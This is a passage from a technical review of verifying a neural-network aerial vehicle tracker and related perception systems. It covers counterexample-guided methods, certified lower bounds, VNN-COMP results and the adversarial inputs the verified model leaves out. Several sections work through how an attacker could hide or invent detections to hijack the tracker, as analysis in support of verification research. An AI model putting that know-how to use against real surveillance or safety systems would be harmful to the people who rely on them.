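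Huang and colleagues state that the redesign improves robustness without compromising tracking precision, but they give no precision figures for the new tracker. Their only numerical comparison of the two designs uses the one scene they had already analysed, so it doesn't show how often the changes would help in other scenes.

### How automatic is the step from counterexample to redesign?

The verifier listed the tracks, but its algorithms do not generate remedies such as a monitor or a second filter. Huang and colleagues examined how the filter had gone wrong, recognised the two patterns, and then designed a remedy for each. Other researchers have automated parts of this process, although they use counterexamples for rather different purposes.

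In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues use counterexamples to improve the model that a verifier searches. A realistic hardware design has too many states to check one by one, so the verifier merges similar states into a smaller, abstract model. This model allows everything the real system can do and usually more, so any property that holds in the model also holds in the real system. If a property fails in the model, the counterexample may be spurious, meaning that the real system could never behave that way.

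The paper's traffic light example shows how an abstract model can produce a false counterexample. The real light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, so it always returns to red. Suppose the abstract model merges green and yellow into one state called "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can now lead to "go", and the model allows a light that stays there forever. The method replays this counterexample on the real system and finds the first step that the real system cannot take. It then splits the merged state at that point and checks the property again. Finding the split that gives the smallest model is NP-hard, so the method uses a faster procedure that usually gives a slightly larger model.

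Clarke and colleagues applied this method to a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, the circuit elements that each store one bit. Two earlier verifiers could not handle the design. The new method found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement. When a counterexample turns out to be real, the method reports it to the user and stops. The tracker's redesign began only after this stage.

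Engineers can repair a neural network more directly, by adding the inputs it gets wrong to its training data. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) does this for a network that detects cars in road scenes. A program generates synthetic pictures from 14 settings, including the background, the number and position of the cars, and the brightness. Because the program places the cars, the correct answer for each picture is known. Whenever the network gets a picture wrong, that picture is added to the training set.

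On ordinary test pictures, the original network had about 98% precision (the share of reported cars that are real) and about 98% recall (the share of real cars that the network finds). On a set of counterexamples found by random sampling, precision fell to 62% and recall to 74%. Retraining with conventional variations, such as cropped, flipped and blurred copies, raised precision on the counterexample sets by an average of 5 percentage points. Retraining with other counterexamples raised it by 14 to 16 points, depending on how the program chose its pictures.

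The loop also records the settings of each failure in what Dreossi and colleagues call an error table. One table suggested that the network had trouble with white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads. When they searched only the settings that an error table had singled out, they found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Using error tables comes closer to the diagnosis that the Liverpool group made by eye.

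Finding new counterexamples took longer with each round. The first set took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth search after more than 50. They treat the rising time as an informal sign of growing assurance. It isn't proof, because the remaining failures might only be harder to find with that search method. Some earlier gains also disappeared. The best network after two rounds had a precision of 86% on the first set of counterexamples, but the four networks from the third round scored between 71% and 84%.

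### Retraining an aircraft taxiing system

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) analysed an experimental Boeing system called TaxiNet, diagnosed its failures and redesigned it. A camera on the aircraft's wing films the runway, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by running simulations under varied conditions. Like other testing, it can't prove that no failures exist.

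In each 30-second simulated run, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

The toolkit recorded the weather, time of day and starting position of every run, and the researchers plotted performance against each. They traced one group of failures to a crossing runway that obscured the markings. The system also did badly on clear afternoons, and the images showed that the aircraft's own shadow moved through the picture at that time of day. When they reran the simulations without shadows, the irregular performance disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle, and the controller then passed every test it had failed, so the fault lay in the network.

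Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network with the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images, conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, with more from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

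Most of the improvement came from a more varied training set, which the researchers could have produced without analysing any failures. Targeting the known weak spots added only about 3 points. It improved performance near the intersection, where the aircraft still tended to stray several metres, but worsened performance along the rest of the runway.

Adding failures to the existing training set worked less well. When Fremont and colleagues extended the randomly chosen set by 20% with more images of the same general kind, the success rate rose from 82% to 85%. The intersection had been correctly diagnosed as a source of failures, but extending the original set with images of it reduced the rate to 73%, which only the new round of testing revealed. Fremont and colleagues say that even a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype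 that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

The tracker's redesign left the networks alone and changed how the filter uses their output. Retraining the networks might make each car harder to hide, but a single filter would still follow the wrong vehicle once the attacker had hidden the right one. Joint filters prevent some of those mistakes however much effort the attacker makes (author's analysis). Fremont and colleagues, however, tested their redesign over thousands of runs, so they could see where it had made things worse.

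Research on camera-based control has since automated more of the analysis. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the possible starting conditions into cells. For each cell, it searches for failures by simulation and computes sound bounds on what the system can do. The method also includes adaptive refinement. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines controller training and verification in one framework.

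### What a more robust filter may cost

One could also keep the tracker's structure and make the filter less sensitive to bad measurements. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that this makes the filter less accurate under normal conditions. They consider filters that correct a fixed share of each innovation, as a steady-state Kalman filter does. For each filter, they calculate the expected squared error under normal conditions and the sensitivity, meaning how fast that error grows as the measurement noise increases.

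They show that, among the best filters of this kind, lower sensitivity always means a larger error under normal conditions. The Kalman filter is at one end, with the smallest error and the highest sensitivity. For the stable systems they analyse, the filter at the other end doesn't use its measurements at all, so measurement noise can't affect it, but it has the largest error.

A simulated vehicle was steered along a set route, once with a Kalman filter and once with a more robust filter. The Kalman filter did better when the measurement noise was as expected, and the robust filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times as high. The same trade-off appeared with simulated clear-weather and rainy-weather camera errors, which didn't follow a normal distribution.

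Al Makdah and colleagues point out that their measure describes the average effect of noisier measurements, not the worst single disturbance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who hides one chosen car. But the aerial tracker faces a similar choice, which can be worked out from its published settings (author's calculations).

An engineer would have to raise the assumed measurement error from 5 pixels to about 25 to stop one wrong detection from pulling the filter's next prediction closer to a car alongside than to the target. Each detection would then shift the filter's estimate less, but the filter would also respond more slowly to real changes of direction. On a long bend of 100 metres radius at 50 kilometres per hour, its predictions would miss the car by about 26 pixels, or 13 metres, compared with 7 pixels at the published setting. The gate would also grow from 17 pixels to 64 unless the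 engineer tightened its limit, and would include many more cars that the filter could mistake for the target.

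## Is the computed attack cost a real guarantee?

The robustness figure combines two calculations. The verifier runs the Kalman filter along every branch of the tree, which shows exactly which missed detections push the track too far. But it relies on an attack tool to find how much the image must change to cause each missed detection. Huang and colleagues conclude that if the attack cost stays at or below 3.10, the accumulated deviation in their scene is guaranteed to stay within 120 pixels. This guarantee holds only if no attacker can hide a detection with a smaller change than the tool found.

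The researchers treat the tool's result as the minimum because DeepFool looks for the shortest distance to the network's decision boundary. They acknowledge that attack algorithms differ in how accurately they measure this distance, and say they chose DeepFool and DeepConcolic as the most popular and powerful. A stronger attack tool will usually get closer to the true minimum, but it still can't prove that it has reached it.

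### How DeepFool looks for the boundary

Let $g(x)$ be the network's score for "vehicle" minus its score for "no vehicle", so that the label changes where $g(x)=0$. If $g$ were a straight-line function of the pixels, a single formula would give the shortest route to the boundary:

$$\Delta x=-\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ lists how quickly the score changes with each pixel. The formula moves the patch in the direction that lowers the score fastest, just far enough to bring the score to zero.

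A real network's score is nonlinear, so the patch usually lands slightly off the boundary. DeepFool then recomputes the gradient there and steps again, repeating until the label changes. The reported attack cost is the distance between the final patch and the original.

Each step uses only the slope at the current position, so the search can miss a nearer part of the boundary that lies in another direction, behind a region where the score rises before it falls.

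This can happen even in a network with one input and three hidden neurons. (The network is invented, and all the figures for it are the author's calculations.) Let $x$ be the change in one pixel's brightness, in arbitrary units, with the original image at $x=0$. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero:

$$a=\max(0,x+1),\qquad b=\max(0,-x-1),\qquad c=\max(0,x-1)$$

$$g(x)=10-4a-10b+3c$$

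The original image has a score of 6, so the network labels it "vehicle". The score initially falls by 4 for each unit that $x$ increases, so DeepFool moves to $x=1.5$. But neuron $c$ switches on at $x=1$, after which the score falls by only 1 per unit, so the score at $x=1.5$ is still 1.5. The next step goes to $x=3$, where the score is zero, and DeepFool reports a cost of 3.

Darkening the pixel would have required a smaller change of 2, which is the true minimum. DeepFool brightened the pixel instead because darkening it first raises the score, to 10 at $x=-1$. Neuron $b$ then switches on, and the score drops to zero at $x=-2$.

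### Which verdicts survive

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum attack cost, because the smallest change that works can't be larger than one already found. However many attacks are found, they don't give a lower bound, because the next one might need a smaller change.

A finding that the tracker is not robust is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is. If an attack with a cost of 6.81 really makes the tracker lose its vehicle, the tracker is not robust at any threshold of 6.81 or more. But this does not prove that the tracker is robust at a threshold of 5, because an undiscovered attack might have a cost of only 4. Although the search over tracks may be exhaustive, the method as a whole is not sound in the sense used for verifiers.

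*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a competing tool that carries a similar risk. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, improves the most promising samples, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found violates it. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 21 problems about image generation, SobolBox gave 19 correct answers and 2 wrong ones.

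The resilience figure of 53.65 pixels doesn't depend on how large the image changes are. It could change only if some detection were impossible to hide.

### Other ways to lose a detection

Even an exact distance to the classifier's boundary might not be the smallest change that hides a vehicle, because the classifier is only one stage of the detector. (The rest of this subsection and the next are the author's analysis of the published pipeline.)

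A vehicle reaches the classifier only if it differs from the background by more than a threshold, which Zhou and Maskell set at 8 grey levels for the full images. Suppose a faint car is 12 levels brighter than the road and covers 100 pixels. Darkening each pixel by 4 levels would stop the car from reaching the classifier. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this change has a Euclidean size of only 0.16. In heavy traffic, an attacker could instead target the regression network that separates vehicles that are close together. The attack cost is the size of the smallest change that hides a detection by any of these routes.

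The original detector's acceptance threshold of 0.8 would lower the cost further, because DeepFool continues until the two labels are equally probable.

Some features of the pipeline make an attack harder than it is in the model. The original detector classifies a separate window for each 5-by-5-pixel cell, and a 10-by-10-pixel car touches between four and nine cells. If an attack fools only one window, the detector may still report the car from the others.

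Timing also limits the attacker. DeepFool can change all four frames when it is applied to the classifier's whole input, but someone who starts tampering at step 6 can't alter frames 3 to 5, which the tracker has already received. An attacker restricted to the current frame controls 441 of the 1,764 values and may need a larger change. Altering the earlier frames in advance could also affect the detections at steps 3 to 5, which the model treats as undisturbed.

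### When one change hides two detections

The model adds up the hiding costs along a track, as though the attacker had to pay for each detection separately. But the windows can share pixels:

| Two windows | Values they share |
|---|---:|
| Neighbouring cells in one frame | 76% |
| Cars side by side, 7 pixels apart, in one frame | 67% |
| The same car in consecutive frames at 50 km/h | 0% |
| The same car in consecutive frames at 30 km/h | 29% |
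| A car, and one frame later the car 22 pixels behind it, both at 50 km/h | 75% |

The value in the last row is high because the following car reaches the place its leader has just left. Its window covers the same ground as the leader's, and three of the four frames are the same.

Suppose two windows share a pixel, and darkening it by 2 units hides the vehicle in each window. Each detection then has a hiding cost of 2, and the model computes a total cost of 4 for hiding both, although the image changes by only 2.

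Whether this breaks the guarantee depends on how the attacker's limit is defined. If the limit applies to the changes summed over all windows, counting shared pixels each time they appear, the sum of the true minimum costs is a valid lower bound. If it applies to the change in the video itself, which seems more natural for someone trying to avoid notice, that sum can be too high.

The published results suggest that the tool measured each window separately from the rest of the attack. One alteration always added exactly 6.81 to the attack cost, whether or not the attacker had already altered an earlier frame. That would be correct if the altered areas never overlapped, but if they did, the later window would already include the earlier alteration, and the remaining cost would normally change.

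The lowest-cost damaging attack in that scene, at 6.81, appears to hide only one detection, so overlap between windows would not reduce its cost. Overlap might reduce the cost of the next attack that breaks the robustness property, which is 11.65. If that attack hid two detections at about 5.8 each, and their windows overlapped heavily, a single change of about 5.8 might hide both, which would be below 6.81.

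A simple bound allows for this. Let $c_i$ be the minimum Euclidean change that hides detection $i$, and suppose that no pixel value appears in more than $N$ of the attacked windows. Adding the squared changes over all the windows counts each altered pixel at most $N$ times, so the total change $\delta$ to the aligned frames satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i^2}$$

For the two windows with the shared pixel, this formula gives $\sqrt{(4+4)/2}=2$, which is the true minimum. In other cases, its result may be well below the true minimum. The formula also requires a guaranteed lower bound on each $c_i$, which DeepFool doesn't provide.

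### How a network verifier finds a lower bound

A network verifier can supply a lower bound on the attack cost of hiding a detection. For a given radius $r$, it tries to prove that no change of size up to $r$ alters the label. If it succeeds, hiding the detection requires a change larger than $r$. Repeating this with larger and smaller radii gives the largest bound the verifier can certify.

The simplest method computes a range for every neuron. In the invented network with $r=1.4$, $x$ lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so $a$ lies between 0 and 2.4, while $b$ and $c$ lie between 0 and 0.4. The lowest conceivable score takes the highest $a$ and $b$ and the lowest $c$:

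$$10-4(2.4)-10(0.4)+3(0)=-3.6$$

The verifier can't rule out a negative score, although the true minimum over this range is 1.6. Interval bounds treat $a$ and $b$ as independent, even though $a$ reaches 2.4 only at $x=1.4$ and $b$ reaches 0.4 only at $x=-1.4$. They certify this network only up to a radius of about 1.14.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line in $x$ instead of a fixed number. Neuron $a$ is 0 at $x=-1.4$ and 2.4 at $x=1.4$, and its graph never rises above the line between those points. The same is true of $b$, whose line falls from 0.4 to 0. Neuron $c$ is never below zero. Substituting these bounds into the score gives

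$$g(x)\;\ge\;10-4\cdot\frac{2.4\,(x+1.4)}{2.8}-10\cdot\frac{0.4\,(1.4-x)}{2.8}$$

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. It equals 6 at $x=-1.4$ and 0.4 at $x=1.4$. The score therefore stays positive, so the verifier has proved the property that interval bounds could not. These lines work up to a radius of 1.5.

A different choice of lines can increase the certified radius. The output of neuron $c$ is also at least $\alpha(x-1)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and using $\alpha=0.375$ raises the radius to 1.69. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, tunes such slopes automatically with the same kind of gradient calculation used to train networks.

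At a radius of 1.9, no choice of $\alpha$ is enough. Branch and bound then divides the problem at a point where a neuron switches on or off. Splitting at $x=1$ leaves two easier cases:

- For $x$ between 1 and 1.9, every neuron is either fully on or fully off, and the score is exactly $3-x$. It is at least 1.1.
- For $x$ between −1.9 and 1, neuron $c$ is off. New lines for $a$ and $b$ over this shorter range show that the score is at least 1.

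Both cases are safe, so the whole range is safe. The same split works for any radius below 2, but at 2 the score reaches zero.

| Method | Result | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepFool | 3 | a change of 3 reaches the boundary |
| Interval bounds | 1.14 | no smaller change can |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | no smaller change can |
| Linear relaxation with a tuned slope | 1.69 | no smaller change can |
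| Branch and bound | 2 | no smaller change can |

A network with thousands of neurons may need many splits, and each split can double the number of cases. The method discards a case as soon as its bound is positive, and its performance depends largely on how early this happens.

The competition results give some idea of how much splitting helps in practice. One entry, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then uses tuned linear relaxation without splitting. On 186 problems about small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, SuperSimple proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does use splitting, proved 139.

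### What would happen to the figure of 6.81

Putting certified lower bounds into the tracker's model would not require a new tree. The Kalman filter's behaviour depends on which detections are missing, so the tracks and their deviations would be the same. Only the attack costs would change, and the smallest total among the damaging tracks would become a lower bound on robustness, provided that the limit counts each window separately. (The figures in this subsection are the author's.)

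Suppose a verifier certified half of DeepFool's attack cost for every detection. The lower bound would then be about 3.4, and the known attack at 6.81 would remain an upper bound. The lower bound would prove robustness for a threshold of 3, and the known attack would refute it for a threshold of 7. Robustness for a threshold of 5 would be unknown.

The certified fraction would probably vary between detections, so a different track might have the lowest certified cost. If the verifier certified a cost of at least 6 for the attack with a computed cost of 6.81, but only 5 for the one with a computed cost of 11.65, the lower bound would be 5. The verifier therefore has to process every detection that a damaging attack hides, not just the one in the lowest-cost known attack.

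If the limit applies to the whole video, the certified values would have to go into the formula for overlapping windows. A tighter alternative is to verify several windows together, by treating two copies of the classifier as one larger network with shared inputs. For two cars 7 pixels apart, this combined network would have 2,352 inputs. The competition's old format for stating problems couldn't express a property involving several applications of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that its 2026 replacement, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express such properties and that tool developers have widely adopted it.

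### Are the tracker's networks small enough?

Zhou and Maskell's two networks are both convolutional. The classifier has 1,764 inputs and the regression network has 8,100. The classifier uses batch normalisation, which rescales values, after each convolutional and fully connected layer. Once training is over, the scaling is fixed, so a verifier can merge it into the neighbouring layer. A verifier can also handle the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because with two labels a probability of 0.8 is equivalent to a score difference of about 1.39.

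Verifiers now handle networks of this input size fairly often. Kaulen and colleagues counted eight teams in the 2025 competition, and the 2026 results cover thirteen tools. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four benchmarks in 2026.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wear of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
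| Fully connected image classifiers | 784–3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained for certification | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The CIFAR-100 networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and had already removed the images that a basic linear relaxation could verify. The tools had 100 seconds for each problem. If the tracker's scene had 15 detections and the verifier tried ten radii for each, the whole job would take at most just over four hours under the same time limit (author's arithmetic), which would be acceptable because the analysis runs offline.

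An unsolved verification problem is also less serious here than in the competition. If the verifier runs out of time at one radius, the largest radius it has already proved is still a valid lower bound.

The size of the changes may be a greater obstacle than the number of inputs. Spread evenly over 1,764 values, a Euclidean change of 6.81 is 0.16 per value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 41 grey levels out of 255. The networks trained for certification faced changes of at most 8 levels, and bounds get looser as the permitted change grows, so a certified value might be far below 6.81. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the same figure is less than a fifth of one grey level. Proving safety against such a small change would be much easier. But a camera that stores whole grey levels would round an evenly spread change away, and DeepFool's attack might then not exist as an actual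 image. (These conversions are the author's.)

Training also affects how tight the bounds are. The hardest benchmark in the table uses networks trained to be easier to certify. One of them classified 83.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2 grey levels. After 1,000 seconds per image, 6.6% were still undecided, compared with 14.3% for a wider version of the network. Zhou and Maskell trained their classifier only to reject false alarms, so its bounds may be looser.

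The tools also measure change differently. Competition problems usually limit the change to each input value separately, whereas DeepFool's costs are normally Euclidean. A proof that no attack succeeds by changing each value by up to $r$ also rules out every Euclidean change of size $r$. But a Euclidean change could be up to 42 times larger and still stay within the per-value limit, because 42 is the square root of 1,764, the number of input values. Converting one guarantee into the other can therefore make it much weaker. Linear relaxation can avoid the conversion, since the lowest value of a linear function over a Euclidean ball has a simple formula (author's analysis).

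The regression network is harder to judge. Its closest counterpart in the competition is a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, with 8,112 inputs and a grid of 13 by 13 cells. A much smaller network replaces the main part of the detector to make verification simpler. The property to verify is that at least one predicted box still locates the object after the image changes. For the tracker, the corresponding property would be that at least one peak remains near the vehicle.

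Certified attack costs for the classifier look achievable, but they might be too low to be useful. Certifying a whole detection would also require bounds for background subtraction and, in dense traffic, for the regression network.

### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors or software libraries may add them in different orders. If the exact score is only slightly above zero, one computer may label a patch "vehicle" and another may not.

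Earlier editions of the competition still accepted a counterexample if it broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the set of permitted inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside those limits.

Under the 2026 rules, the input must respect the limits exactly. The organisers run it through one fixed version of a reference program and check the output. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the software.

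Some tools account for rounding in the proof. PyRAT, which came third, does so for floating-point errors when its analysis runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. For the tracker, a simpler precaution would be to require a score slightly above zero. In the invented network, the score falls by 10 per unit near the closest boundary, so a margin of 0.001 would shorten the certified radius by only 0.0001 (author's calculation). The margin would have to exceed the largest rounding difference between the verifier and the computer that runs the tracker.

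Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The 2026 results list 955 answers from Agate, a new tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its developer traced part of the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. ACT had ten, even though it compares its computed bounds with actual runs of the network to catch such errors.

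SoundnessBench, one of the 2026 benchmarks, is designed to expose false proofs by including problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. Independent checks may become more important if more tools are built like Vibecheck, which came second. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with no recorded errors. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

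Even a checked proof would apply only to one particular network file. Zhou and Maskell published their detector as MATLAB code, while the competition uses ONNX, a common exchange format. A conversion that handled image borders or brightness scaling differently would produce a slightly different network, as would storing the weights with fewer digits to make the detector run faster. Anyone deploying the tracker would need to verify the converted network with the same image preparation the running system uses.

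## Which adversarial inputs does the verified model leave out?

Even with exact figures for how much an attack must change the pixels, the model would cover only small changes that make a real detection disappear. An attacker may also be able to move detections, create false ones, or interfere with the steps before the neural networks. Bad weather and faulty equipment can also mislead the tracker.

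### Invented detections

Huang and colleagues argue that only a limited number of wrong detections can reach the filter, because background subtraction passes only moving objects to the networks. They conclude that a verifier can list and bound the possible deviations at each step. This works if the attacker can only hide vehicles, since the filter must then choose among the real ones that remain, but an attacker who can create detections could put one where there is no vehicle.

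An attacker could alter the window around one of the many blobs that the classifier normally discards, so that the classifier accepts the blob. The number of blobs is finite, so a verifier could add a transition for each one and record how much the attacker must alter the window to create that detection. The tree would grow, but the search would work as before.

If the attacker can also paint new blobs into the video, a false detection can appear anywhere in the gate. (All calculations about the tracker in this section are the author's and, unless stated otherwise, assume an established track, exact detections and steady speeds.) The gate has a radius of 17 pixels and contains about 940 whole-pixel positions. Over four frames, these positions would give about 780 billion tracks, compared with at most 625 for four real detections. Even a list of all those tracks would be incomplete, because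 blob centres can fall between pixels.

Suppose the target drives along an empty road. The attacker hides it for one frame and places a false vehicle at the edge of the gate. The filter accepts the false vehicle, which moves its position estimate by 11.5 pixels and its velocity estimate by 6 pixels per frame. The target is now just outside the gate, so the attacker no longer needs to hide it and can simply place another false vehicle at the edge of each new gate. After $n$ frames, the deviation in pixels is

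$$d_n \approx 11.5\,n + 3\,n(n-1)$$

This puts the track 29 pixels off course after two frames and 82 pixels, or 41 metres, after four. If the attack covers steps 6 to 9, the track is about 320 pixels from the target at the end of a 20-step run. The published model contains no damaging attack on this road, because a filter without detections keeps its estimated speed and stays with the target. The runtime monitor would not raise an alarm during the attack, since the filter accepts a detection in every frame. It would raise one at step 10, when the false vehicles no longer appear and the gate is empty, but by then the track is more than 100 pixels off course. Joint filters would not prevent the attack unless the false vehicle was matched to another filter.

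The gate still limits each step, and the formula gives the largest possible deviation when the filter accepts a detection in every frame. A guarantee is still conceivable, but the deviation it allows grows with the square of the attack's length, regardless of traffic. To compute how much an attack must change the input, the verifier would also need the smallest change that creates a vehicle at each possible position.

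### Detections in the wrong place

The regression network reports positions on a grid of 3-pixel squares, so an attacker who tampers with its window might move a detection by one or more squares. Huang and colleagues rely on new control algorithms to prevent such errors. They cite two, neither of which is used in the tracker they describe. One keeps a control system's states bounded, and the other estimates the state of a particular kind of neural network when an attacker blocks its communications.

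The Kalman filter handles small shifts fairly well. Its corrections are linear, and its gain doesn't depend on the measured position, so the effects of shifts in different frames add up. If no detection moves by more than $s$ pixels, the position estimate moves by at most about $1.24s$, however long the attack lasts. This holds for shifts of up to about 6 pixels, provided no other car is nearer to the prediction than the shifted detection is.

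Larger shifts can push the target out of the gate. If the attacker moves the detection by 6, 12 and then 18 pixels in consecutive frames, the next prediction is 22 pixels from the target. The gate widens in frames without a detection, so on an empty road the filter finds the target again after two such frames, but in traffic it might accept another car first.

A verifier could carry a whole region of possible estimates from frame to frame instead of using a separate branch for every small shift, as long as another tool had proved a limit on the size of the shifts.

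### Tampering before the networks

Image registration affects every detection in the frame, and the tracker also uses the result to correct the estimated position. An error of 0.1 degrees in the computed rotation moves a point 5,000 pixels from the centre of rotation by about 9 pixels, half the radius of the gate. An attacker would need a large set of false pairs of points that agree with one another to mislead RANSAC.

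One such alteration could change many detections at once, so the model could no longer add up a separate cost for each detection. It would also need transitions for different alignments, and a projective transformation has eight continuous parameters.

Tampering with the background has a delayed effect, because each frame remains part of the background for the next four or five frames. If the background is the median of five frames, an attacker who alters a pixel in three of them can set its background value freely. With such tampering, the filter's estimate and covariance would no longer determine what can happen next, so each state in the model would also have to include the recent frames.

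### Physical objects, weather and faults

A painted roof or a printed patch stays on the car. The attacker makes it once and can't switch it on for step 6 and off for step 9, and it has to work from every angle from which the aircraft films the car. To cover such attacks, the model would have to measure the attacker's effort per object and link the outcomes in all the frames where the object appears. The size of the pixel change would also be a poor measure of effort, since a grey car cover changes many pixels but is easy to buy.

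A cloud's shadow can hide several vehicles at once. The tree already covers these missed detections if they fall within the attacked frames, but the attack cost doesn't indicate how likely the shadow is. Huang and colleagues introduce their main experiment by asking how well the system withstands natural disturbances, but their costs can't be used to determine that.

The verified model excludes component failures, such as wrong values in the filter's matrices or a faulty neuron, which are left to future work. Even a dropped frame can put the target outside the gate. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 44 pixels between the frames before and after the dropped one, but the filter expects 22. A car driving 11 metres behind the target is then exactly at the predicted position. To cover this case, the model would need a transition that doesn't involve tampering with the images.

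### Changes of brightness and viewpoint

Formal methods can address some of these changes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, pointed out that a norm ball describes ordinary variation poorly. In their example, a brightened picture of a digit was further from the original than a noisy one (17.16 against 16.02), although the brightened digit was easier to recognise. A ball large enough to include the brightened picture would also include the noisy one.

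They instead require the network $N$ to give the same label after every permitted transformation $T_d$ of an image $x$:

$$N(T_d(x)) = N(x)\quad\text{for all } d \in D$$

The range $D$ might contain all shifts of up to one pixel, or all changes of contrast within 1%. The tool VENUS treats the transformation as extra layers in front of the network and translates the combined network into linear constraints, some with yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, it finds any transformation in the range that changes the label.

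The experiments tested a network of 1,481 nodes on 100 digits that it classified correctly, with a limit of 200 seconds per digit. For the four smaller ranges of brightness and contrast, VENUS gave a result for all 100 digits and found only 2 robust. For shifts of up to one pixel, it gave a result for 5 and found none robust. The method adds noise around each transformed image to allow for movements of less than a pixel, which may partly explain why so few digits were robust. The counts for zoom are inconsistent. Seven digits are listed as robust for all zoom factors from 2 to 9, so at least seven should be robust from 2 to 7, but the results for that range list only two robust digits and three without a result.

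Camera movement is harder to describe because it changes the perspective. In the lecture slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) calls for specifications based on camera movement and lighting, and cites a workshop paper on camera motion by Hu, Liu and Zhao. Hu also helped to propose MetaRoom, a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, which uses convolutional networks with four or six layers and colour images of 32 by 56 pixels. The permitted movements include a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and Ladner and colleagues still describe the movements in the 2026 edition as tiny. The benchmark gives the verifier a range for each pixel, computed from a detailed 3D scan of a room. These ranges also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position could produce.

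*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the link between the camera's position and the pixels. The method works out how each pixel's brightness depends on the camera's movement, fits straight lines to sampled values, and then shifts the lines far enough to cover everything between the samples. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 at 0 degrees and 0.6 at 1 degree, and can change by at most 0.4 per degree. Its brightness between those angles can't exceed 0.75, and more samples would lower this limit.

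They report that their method runs up to 89% faster than an earlier one, with bounds 7% tighter. They also found weaknesses to camera motion in competition networks and in a runway classifier. Their method assumes a mostly flat scene. It uses a homography, the same kind of projective transformation that the aerial tracker uses for registration, so it might show how a small alignment error affects a window of open road. It would not cover parallax from buildings and trees, which causes many of the tracker's false alarms.

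### Bounding boxes and key points

For object detectors, a verifier has to show that the reported position stays close to the true one. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) measures this closeness by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The method computes a range for each edge of the predicted box, then finds the box within those ranges that has the lowest intersection over union with the true box.

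Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and each predicted edge is at most 1 pixel out of place. The worst box is 8 by 8 pixels and scores 64%. A simpler calculation bounds the shared area and the total area separately. It combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area for a 12 by 12 box, and gets 64/180, or 36%. With a threshold of 50%, only the first calculation proves that the detection is stable. (The numbers are invented.)

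Cohen and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on 40 synthetic images of a runway in Reykjavík, each 256 by 256 pixels. The table shows the percentage of boxes they could certify at the 50% threshold. Both calculations used the same bounds on the edges.

| Permitted change | Simple calculation | Exact worst box |
|---|---:|---:|
| Noise of 0.0004 per value | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise of 0.0008 per value | 0.0% | 27.8% |
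| Brightness, 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
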